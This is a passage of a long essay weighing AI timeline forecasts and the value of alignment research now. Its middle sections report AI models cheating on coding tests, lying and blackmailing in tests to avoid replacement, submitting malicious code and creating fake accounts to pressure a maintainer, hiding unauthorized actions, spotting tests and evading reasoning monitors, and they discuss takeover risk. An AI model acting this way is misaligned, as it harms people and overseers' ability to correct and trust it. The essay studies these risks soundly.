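| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both wrong about AI, the superforecasters much more so. The chance of all four outcomes happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 1 in 43 and experts at 1 in 12. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. They aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them.

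Yet over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median climate expert predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. So the AI experts' better record on AI is only moderate evidence that they understood it better.

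A formula that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters in both groups and did at least as well as their combined median. This is some evidence for extrapolating trends, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, and such questions suit a simple formula.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to score because so many of its predictions include numbers and dates. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

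They use the pace to make a new forecast. The scenario came out in April 2025, and they calculate that it has coding fully automated 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 1.75 / 0.75, or 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. Across the whole range of grades, the date would move by only nine months, from March 2027 at 90% of the pace to December 2027 at 65%.

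AI 2027 overestimated some developments and underestimated others. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and that AI companies would protect themselves against organised cybercriminals, but neither has happened. However, it predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, as Todd points out. It also placed OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap between the top American companies was at most about two months in early 2026.

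The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first review, weighting each category of prediction equally put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The review reported the lower figure as the better guide, which counts in its favour.

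It also depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. For example, AI's contribution to AI research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in August. Three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the same group estimated that it was five months ahead.

The grades so far cover only AI 2027's less dramatic early predictions, not the ones about 2027 that made it famous. Someone who extended the trends of 2024 and didn't believe in an intelligence explosion could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

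### Which predictions get counted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which records "the loudest public predictions about AI", makes AI forecasting look much less accurate than the grades for AI 2027 do. Of the 11 predictions it had logged by 4 September, five had settled, and only one of those had come true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky correctly predicted, in a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Four other predictions were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton said AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei said it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce that year.

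A list of widely publicized predictions will contain many misses, because bold claims about the near future get the most attention. "No AI will replace radiologists by 2021" was a correct forecast, but it wouldn't have made headlines. Predictions with early deadlines also resolve first. Suppose ten people predict that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2021, 2022 and so on up to 2030, and it arrives in 2026. At the end of 2025, there are five misses and no hits. A year later there are also five hits, including the 2030 prediction, even though its date was four years too late.

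Whether a forecast counts as accurate also depends on how it is graded. Hinton said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger lists his forecast as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but that growth doesn't show whether AI or radiologists read scans better. Amodei's claim seems to have been wrong more about timing, at least inside the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

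The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a better record with its year-ahead predictions. Of the 69 it has graded, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. But it chooses and grades its own predictions, and a 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, since it would be excellent for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

Selection also distorts forecasters' reputations. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and theirs are the forecasts that others will later share. Daniel Kokotajlo's record is too detailed for luck to explain all of it. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then AI agents. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held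 up while his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. For example, he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. A good record on technology may therefore be little evidence that a forecaster can predict whether governments will slow AI down or whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips, either of which could change when AGI arrives.

Todd's comparison could have the same problem. FrontierMath scores, programming contest results and revenue all grew very fast, and they interest people partly for that reason.

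### From benchmark scores to general AI

Accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
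|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

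Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. But the people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did slightly worse than those who gave later dates, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks high scores mean AI can nearly do the job and the other doesn't. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

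Correcting AGI forecasts by the size of earlier errors assumes that AI will overcome the remaining obstacles to AGI as fast as it improved at mathematics. In 2025 Todd expected AI to take about five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it reached 94% in about one year. Dividing the 24 years until LEAP's median date for AGI by the same factor of five would give 2031. Anyone who chose 2050 because they expected slow progress on hard, checkable problems should now choose a much earlier date. Someone who chose 2050 because AI can't run a business or learn on the job has less to revise, but they still have to explain why even the survey's enthusiasts underestimated AI revenue by half.

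Forecasts of weak general AI itself have erred in the opposite direction. In July 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus was January 2026, and the question was still open months after that date. One missed median is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since a good forecaster's medians should come too early half the time, and this question could still resolve to a past date. Open Philanthropy summarises earlier analyses which found that Metaculus forecasts on AI questions were better than chance but less accurate than the site's forecasts in general.

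One recent failed prediction makes the video game criterion look easier to meet. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten predictions for the year, including one that AI would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a ten-year-old without special help. The forecaster counts this as already falsified because Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play in June. But Pokémon battles are turn-based, so they don't test the timing that *Montezuma's Revenge* requires.

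The ranges people put around their forecasts also deserve some suspicion. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

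### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters on its test, which has questions on topics such as share prices, elections and sport.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its human baseline is old. Another complaint is that the systems may be copying market prices. Many of the questions come from betting sites, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The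 copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found none that reliably beat the market price, and the superforecasters didn't either.

Live contests avoid the problem of old human scores. According to Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build these systems, says he now thinks language models are close to the best humans. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

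Success in forecasting contests may not help much with predicting when AGI will arrive. The contest questions cover events such as an election in Nepal or an attack by one country on another, and the answers arrive within weeks or months. Forecasters can learn from thousands of similar past events and can usually consult a market price. AGI has no past cases, and the nearest thing to a price is the opinion of the same people who have been underestimating AI. Forecasters also do well on most questions by betting that little will change, a habit that has failed on AI. In 2026, the AI forecasters gave the same low odds as the humans on a famous mathematical problem.

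AI systems are also weaker on conditional questions, such as when AGI would arrive if governments limited the supply of chips. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

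## Would alignment be ready in the time that remains?

Alignment will probably not be ready in time if the forecasts for 2027 are right. AI companies have become fairly good at correcting bad behaviour that they can see and measure, but nobody knows how to align a system whose work people can no longer check.

The expected danger comes from the stronger systems that developers may build after weak general AI, rather than from weak general AI itself. The arrival date of weak general AI therefore matters mainly as the start of the interval before any stronger system arrives, and the length of that interval matters at least as much as the date.

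### How long is the interval?

The usual estimate of the time between weak general AI and the first superintelligence comes from *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a Metaculus question by the user casens.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12 months | 42 months | 142 months |
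| July 2025 | 320 | 8 months | 30 months | 120 months |
| October 2025 | 332 | 9 months | 33 months | 135 months |

In March 2026 the median was 34.5 months, and it had stayed near three years since the previous summer. Individual forecasts vary widely. In July 2025 the crowd put 12.1% of the probability on an interval of more than 50 years and 1.2% on less than a day. A smooth curve through the quartiles gives about a 30% chance of less than a year. Alignment researchers might therefore have anywhere from almost no time to a whole career after weak general AI arrives.

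Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) concerns a superintelligent oracle, which usually means a system that answers questions but doesn't act on its own. In March 2025 the median forecast was 19.1 months, with quartiles of 5 and 98 months. Forecasters expected an oracle well before a full superintelligence. If they are right, people would for a while have a system that outthinks them but only gives advice. This could help alignment research a lot if the advice was honest, but making it honest is also an alignment problem. Developers already sell agents that act, so a long oracle stage looks unlikely.

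### Adding the interval to the date

At the end of June 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 7 February 2027 for weak general AI. Adding July's median interval of 29.9 months gives August 2029, but that isn't the median date for superintelligence and is probably too early.

Either stage could finish decades late but at most about two and a half years early, so an early finish in one rarely makes up for a long delay in the other. If the lengths of the two stages were independent, smooth curves through the published quartiles would give only about a 40% chance of superintelligence by August 2029, and a 50% chance by around 2031.

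The lengths of the two stages probably aren't independent, because slow progress in AI would stretch both. If a longer first stage always came with a longer second one, adding the medians would be correct and give August 2029. If the link is weaker, the date falls between August 2029 and the date calculated by assuming independence.

### Could the milestone come too late to be a warning?

Weak general AI may not arrive before more powerful systems, and so may not give warning of them. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, possibly before the crowd's September 2027 median for weak general AI. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI research can keep accelerating without more chips. In that case, superintelligence would arrive within a few months of the crowd's date for weak general AI.

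The judges could also decide later that a model from September 2026 already qualified. The interval would then have begun before anyone noticed, and 34.5 months from that date is July 2029. In either case, the Metaculus question is a poor warning signal.

### A 1% chance of solving the control problem

The control problem is roughly the hard case of alignment, where the AI is more capable than people. In December 2024, 211 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* gave a median probability of 1% that it would be solved before weak general AI exists. The quartiles were 1% and 4%, so most forecasters thought this very unlikely.

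A 1% forecast doesn't imply a 99% chance of disaster, because weak general AI would be too limited to cause one by itself and researchers could keep working during the interval. The title also leaves open what counts as a solution. Some people would want proof that a method works on any system, however capable, while others would accept techniques that work well enough in practice. Nobody has solved computer security in the strict sense, for example, but it works well enough for people to bank online. A forecaster could therefore answer 1% and still expect developers to manage each new generation of models.

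The 1% figure is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that the interval between weak general AI and superintelligence will be long enough to solve alignment. In November 2024, the median date for weak general AI was about 34 months away, and the median interval from then to superintelligence was 42 months. If the monthly chance of a solution stays constant, a 1% chance over 34 months becomes only a little over 2% over the full 76. Someone who accepts the 1% but expects alignment to be ready for superintelligence must therefore think that research will speed up greatly, most obviously because AI will do it.

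### How aligned are today's models?

Alignment improved quickly in 2025. Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that in early 2025, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he now thinks aged badly.

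Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is an automated audit. One AI puts the model in a difficult situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave, and another AI judges the transcript. By this measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the best of them. The remedies were simple. Adding some training data aimed at behaviour like blackmail reduced that behaviour to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests.

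Good behaviour in one kind of test is only useful if it carries over to other situations. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it can. They trained older Claude models on documents about the principles Claude should follow, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone with an ethical dilemma. The models then behaved better on tests that looked nothing like this material. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and training worked better when the models also learned to explain why one action was better than another.

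In December, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalise in experiments, because Lindsey is describing what often happens in practice. His account is newer and covers more capable models, so it should count for more in judging where companies stand now.

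Recent incidents support him. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents came after Anthropic had reduced comparable behaviour in its own tests to nearly zero.

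Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In 2025, Leike thought this made little difference, because when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. That was a reasonable argument about Opus 4.5, but suspicion has since become much more common. In the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good results from such a model are weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

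### Why the risk from current models is low

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July 2026 was low. This is reassuring, but METR was reviewing Anthropic's case about automated research, not judging whether the models were well aligned.

METR's earlier review, from May, shows that such a conclusion can depend very little on alignment. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence indicated that the model couldn't automate research in the important fields. A model that can't do something dangerous is safe whatever its aims, but that protection disappears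 as models become more capable.

Anthropic has also become slightly less confident. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it is very unlikely that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, it thinks its other safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models not having such misalignment, and part of the evidence for that comes from alignment tests. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they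 get larger.

Alignment can also improve too slowly to keep up with the responsibility models are given. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks without supervision. It will misbehave five times as often in total, and a more capable model can do more damage each time. The computer scientist Boaz Barak raises roughly this worry in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes.

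Some people at Anthropic have the same mixed view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want. But he remains very worried about future models.

### Can monitoring make up for it?

A developer who doubts a model's alignment can watch what it does. Typically, another AI checks the model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting, and blocks anything dangerous. This depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

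Monitoring models is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected when it warned about the problem in May. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

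Researchers can also look for signs of misalignment in a model's internal activity, and Lindsey's team is working on this. But UK AISI says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. This is a bad time to lose visible reasoning, because companies are giving their models more of the research. The loss may not be permanent, since developers could choose to train models that reason visibly, but they would have to value that more than the extra performance.

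### Getting AI to do the work

Leike calls today's alignment work "easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. He considers aligning systems that people can't understand an unsolved problem. His plan is for researchers to build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, check that they can trust it, and let it work out how to align superintelligence. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field.

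AI can already do part of alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a target model for about half an hour and looked for improvements. The best methods reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the model's abilities, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced worse methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

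This is impressive, but all ten problems have public benchmarks, so the agents could check whether a method was working. No comparable benchmark measures whether a superintelligence is hiding something. Leike says his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though much of its research on supervising AI focused on them. He suggests working around this by letting models try many ideas and then replicate the most interesting results.

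A comment on Leike's essay points out a weakness in relying on replication. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 170,000. If the reviewers are ten copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could be as high as 30%. Using models from different companies would help, but less so if they were trained on similar data.

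Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, said in a November 2026 lecture reported by Forbes Australia that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. An automated alignment researcher that did the same would produce work that looks right to the people checking it, whether or not it is.

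Even the more hopeful estimates leave considerable risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and companies invested heavily in safety.

Leike and the AI Futures forecasters disagree mainly about how long AI will stay near the human level in research, and less about current methods. His plan depends on a period when AI is good enough to do alignment research and people can still follow what it does. He expects a gradual transition, but warns that automated research could speed up progress so much that little time is left to align superintelligence. Two years would be enough for researchers to check the AI's early results, find out where its judgment fails and correct it, but if the period lasts only two months, the AI may be beyond their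 understanding before they have decided whether to trust it.

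## Does a nearer date raise the value of alignment research now?

A nearer date raises the value of alignment research if extra work can still make a difference before dangerous AI arrives, but lowers it if the date is so near that almost nothing can help. The calculation is simple, but most of its inputs are guesses. The most important guess is how much researchers could achieve in a couple of years.

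### From an early date to a high priority

The argument for urgency needs five premises:

1. AI that would be catastrophic if misaligned has a substantial chance of arriving soon.
2. At the current rate of work, researchers probably won't have solved alignment by then.
3. Extra work now would noticeably improve their chances.
4. Other people won't do that work anyway.
5. The same people and money would achieve less on other problems, or on alignment at a later date.

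A forecast for weak general AI is only indirect evidence of when more dangerous systems will arrive. The claim that alignment won't be ready for them already has good support.

Most of the dispute is about whether extra work would help, whether others would do it anyway, and what else the same people could do. A nearer date strengthens the case for alignment research now because others have less time to do the work, but weakens it because the work has less time to succeed.

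### Adding up the value over possible dates

Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so the calculation has to cover every possible date:

value of extra work = sum over dates of (probability of arrival then × effect of the work if AI arrives then)

The effect is how much one more researcher-year now raises the chance of solving alignment before the AI arrives, which depends on how much other work people will have done by then. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their estimates of the work it needs are spread over several orders of magnitude. Alignment, for example, might take a thousand researcher-years or a million.

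If the amount of work needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, doubling the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success at any scale. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth a hundred times more at the lower total. In general, the effect of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline.

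Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2, 8 or 25 years, and that 1,000 researchers work on alignment now, with their number growing by 20% a year. The total work done after *T* years is then 1,000 × (1.2^*T* − 1) / ln 1.2. These inputs are only illustrative:

| Arrival in | Probability | Researcher-years by then | Share of the value of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 2,400 | 85% |
| 8 years | 40% | 18,100 | 15% |
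| 25 years | 30% | 518,000 | 0.4% |

The shares come from dividing the probability of each case by the total work done in it, then comparing the results. The two-year case gets most of the value, even though it has less than a third of the probability, because an extra researcher would contribute a much larger part of the work. In the 25-year case, nearly all the work would come from people who haven't joined the field yet.

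The growth rate doesn't change this much. The two-year share would be 71% if the field stopped growing and 98% if it doubled every year. Counting past work makes a similar difference. If the field had always grown by 20% a year, it would already have done about 5,500 researcher-years of work, and the two-year share would be 68%.

The result is much more sensitive to what researchers can do in two years. If their work in the two-year case is only a tenth as effective as the formula implies, perhaps because companies have already settled on their methods, the two-year share falls to 35% and the eight-year case has the largest share, at 63%.

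This penalty can even reverse the effect of a nearer date. In the original example, moving ten percentage points of probability from eight years to two raises the value of extra work by 24%. If work in the two-year case is only a tenth as effective as the formula implies, the same move lowers the value by 4%. News that AI is coming sooner reduces the value of extra alignment research whenever work in the two-year case is less than about 13% as effective as the formula implies (2,400 divided by 18,100).

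### How neglected is alignment?

Only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year, which would bring it to nearly 800 by the end of 2026. This count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses some academics and company staff who do similar research under another name. It also includes people who test or secure models, which isn't quite the same as aligning them. The example's figure of 1,000 is therefore only roughly right.

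The field could soon grow faster. Fellowships for technical safety research expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, far more than the number of people already doing such work. But organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise them, so many graduates may not find jobs in the field.

Funding for AI safety may become easier to find. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, was waiting on two stock-market listings for its next $40 billion a year. Coefficient Giving also funds other causes, and AI shares can lose value, but even a small part of that sum would be a lot for a field of this size.

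Public attention has grown too. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that interest surged after his post and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

If alignment research does attract more people and money, they will help much more with AI that comes in eight years than in two, because training a researcher or starting an organisation takes time. The claim that nobody else will do the work is therefore much stronger for the next two years than for the 2030s.

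The example also assumes that each year of research is equally useful whenever AI arrives, but researchers often work with a particular date in mind. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may focus on it too much compared with longer-term work. If he is right, work that pays off only in the 2030s is more neglected than the size of the field suggests. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how the field divides its effort between early and late dates, which would help to show whether Ord is right.

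### Would later work be better informed?

Someone who waits will know more about what needs doing. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a person who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

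Ord also gave reasons to start some work early. Changing a field's direction helps more when the field has a long way to go, and early training is useful for more years. Recruitment compounds, so he thought an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this reason, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years ahead would be enough.

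His advice was to put more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and more into specific research after that. But when he wrote it, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts was 2040, about 26 years away. More than a decade later, researchers can run experiments on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. If AI arrives in two years, there will be no later, better-informed period in which to do the work. Nearsightedness is still a good reason to discount specific research if AI is 25 years away.

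Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on the choice. He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon", meaning within 20 years of 2015, with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from then. He multiplied three ratios, using estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford:

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arriving soon to probability of arriving later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
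| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon to its relevance if AI comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work done if AI comes later to total work done if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, which means that extra work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late arrival. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave these estimates even though they thought late arrival was more than four times as likely. This is weak evidence because the estimates varied so much. Multiplying the lowest three gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest three gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

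The calculation above assumes that an extra year of research adds one year to the total and has no other effect. But good research attracts people, who attract more people, so he also tried the opposite assumption, that extra work now makes the total 1% larger and keeps it 1% larger from then on. A 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 2,400 researcher-years or 518,000, so under this assumption an early deadline doesn't make work today more valuable.

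On this assumption, Cotton-Barratt multiplied the probability ratio of 0.22 by 3, because his colleagues thought people had by then done three times as much work on the later problem. The result was 0.66, which makes later-focused work about 1.5 times as valuable as earlier-focused work. In the example with three dates, the shares would match the probabilities, at 30%, 40% and 30%. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. Training a dozen researchers fits the model with growth better than fixing a flaw in next year's systems does.

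Forecasts have moved much earlier since 2015. If his other medians still held, even the model with growth would favour preparing for early arrival once it was more than a third as likely as later arrival (25% against 75%). Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues put the probability of arrival by 2035, when his "soon" period ends, far above that threshold. The median LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is still below it.

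AI may do most of the research, which is now another reason to wait. If it adds the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years shortly before dangerous AI arrives, whenever that is, an extra year of human work now would be worth only about 5% of its value in the original example. The eight-year case would then account for slightly more of that value than the two-year case, at 50% compared with 43%.

This objection is serious for human work that AI could soon repeat, but much weaker for research on how to check what the AI produces. If nobody can tell whether the AI's results are honest, the 100,000 researcher-years may be worth very little, so human research on checking those results could be worth far more than one more year added to the total.

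### Could anyone still help if AI came in two years?

Conditions would be bad for safety if AI arrived very soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes a world in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. Progress in that world is probably rapid and driven mostly by software. Governments have made no binding international agreements, and people have little time to use AI that they still control before superintelligence arrives. Researchers could reasonably conclude that their work could not help in such a world, and prepare for a later date instead.

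However, high risk alone is a poor reason to give up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. When the starting risk is 75%, the same shift lowers it to 51%, a drop of 24 percentage points compared with 11 in the safer case.

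A standard formula for risk shows why. If the total hazard over a period is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Both of Gan's results are close to what halving *H* would give:

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance after halving the hazard | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 25% | 13% | 12 |
| 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 95% | 78% | 17 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3 |

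Halving the hazard raises the chance of survival most when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and raises it more at 99% than at 10%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% should therefore still care about early arrival, if research can reduce the hazard by a similar proportion at that level of risk.

That condition may not hold. The company in Gan's model redirects a large amount of computing power, which an extra researcher has no authority to do. If alignment also needs at least 10,000 researcher-years, the 2,400 available in two years won't be enough, and one more researcher-year will make no difference. The formula in the worked example assumes that nobody can rule out an easy solution. Someone who can rule one out should give the two-year case much less weight.

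Some kinds of alignment work produce results quickly. In 2025, for example, Anthropic nearly eliminated blackmail by its models in its own tests. People working now also know which companies are likely to build the first dangerous systems and roughly how those systems will work. Taylor and MacAskill add that many safety researchers work at or with the leading companies, so a useful method has a good chance of being adopted.

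Work on visible faults in current kinds of models therefore seems likely to be more than 13% as effective in the two-year case as the formula implies. Nobody has a comparable record of success with deception that people can't detect, so an estimate below 13% would be reasonable for that work.

### Do later dates offer more influence?

Taylor and MacAskill define leverage as the impact someone can expect to have if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if people would have a good future without one. The formula for the value of extra work should therefore include the quality of that future as well as the chance of reaching it.

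They each guessed the chance that a future without AI takeover would avoid several other failures. Extreme concentration of power is one of these, and so are wars and engineered pandemics. People with bad values might end up in charge, or societies might fix their values before thinking them through. Multiplying the chances gives a rough value for the future in each case:

| Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
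|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's numbers and 54% more by MacAskill's. They think a small group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives very soon, and authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are more likely to lead if it arrives late. But they also say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

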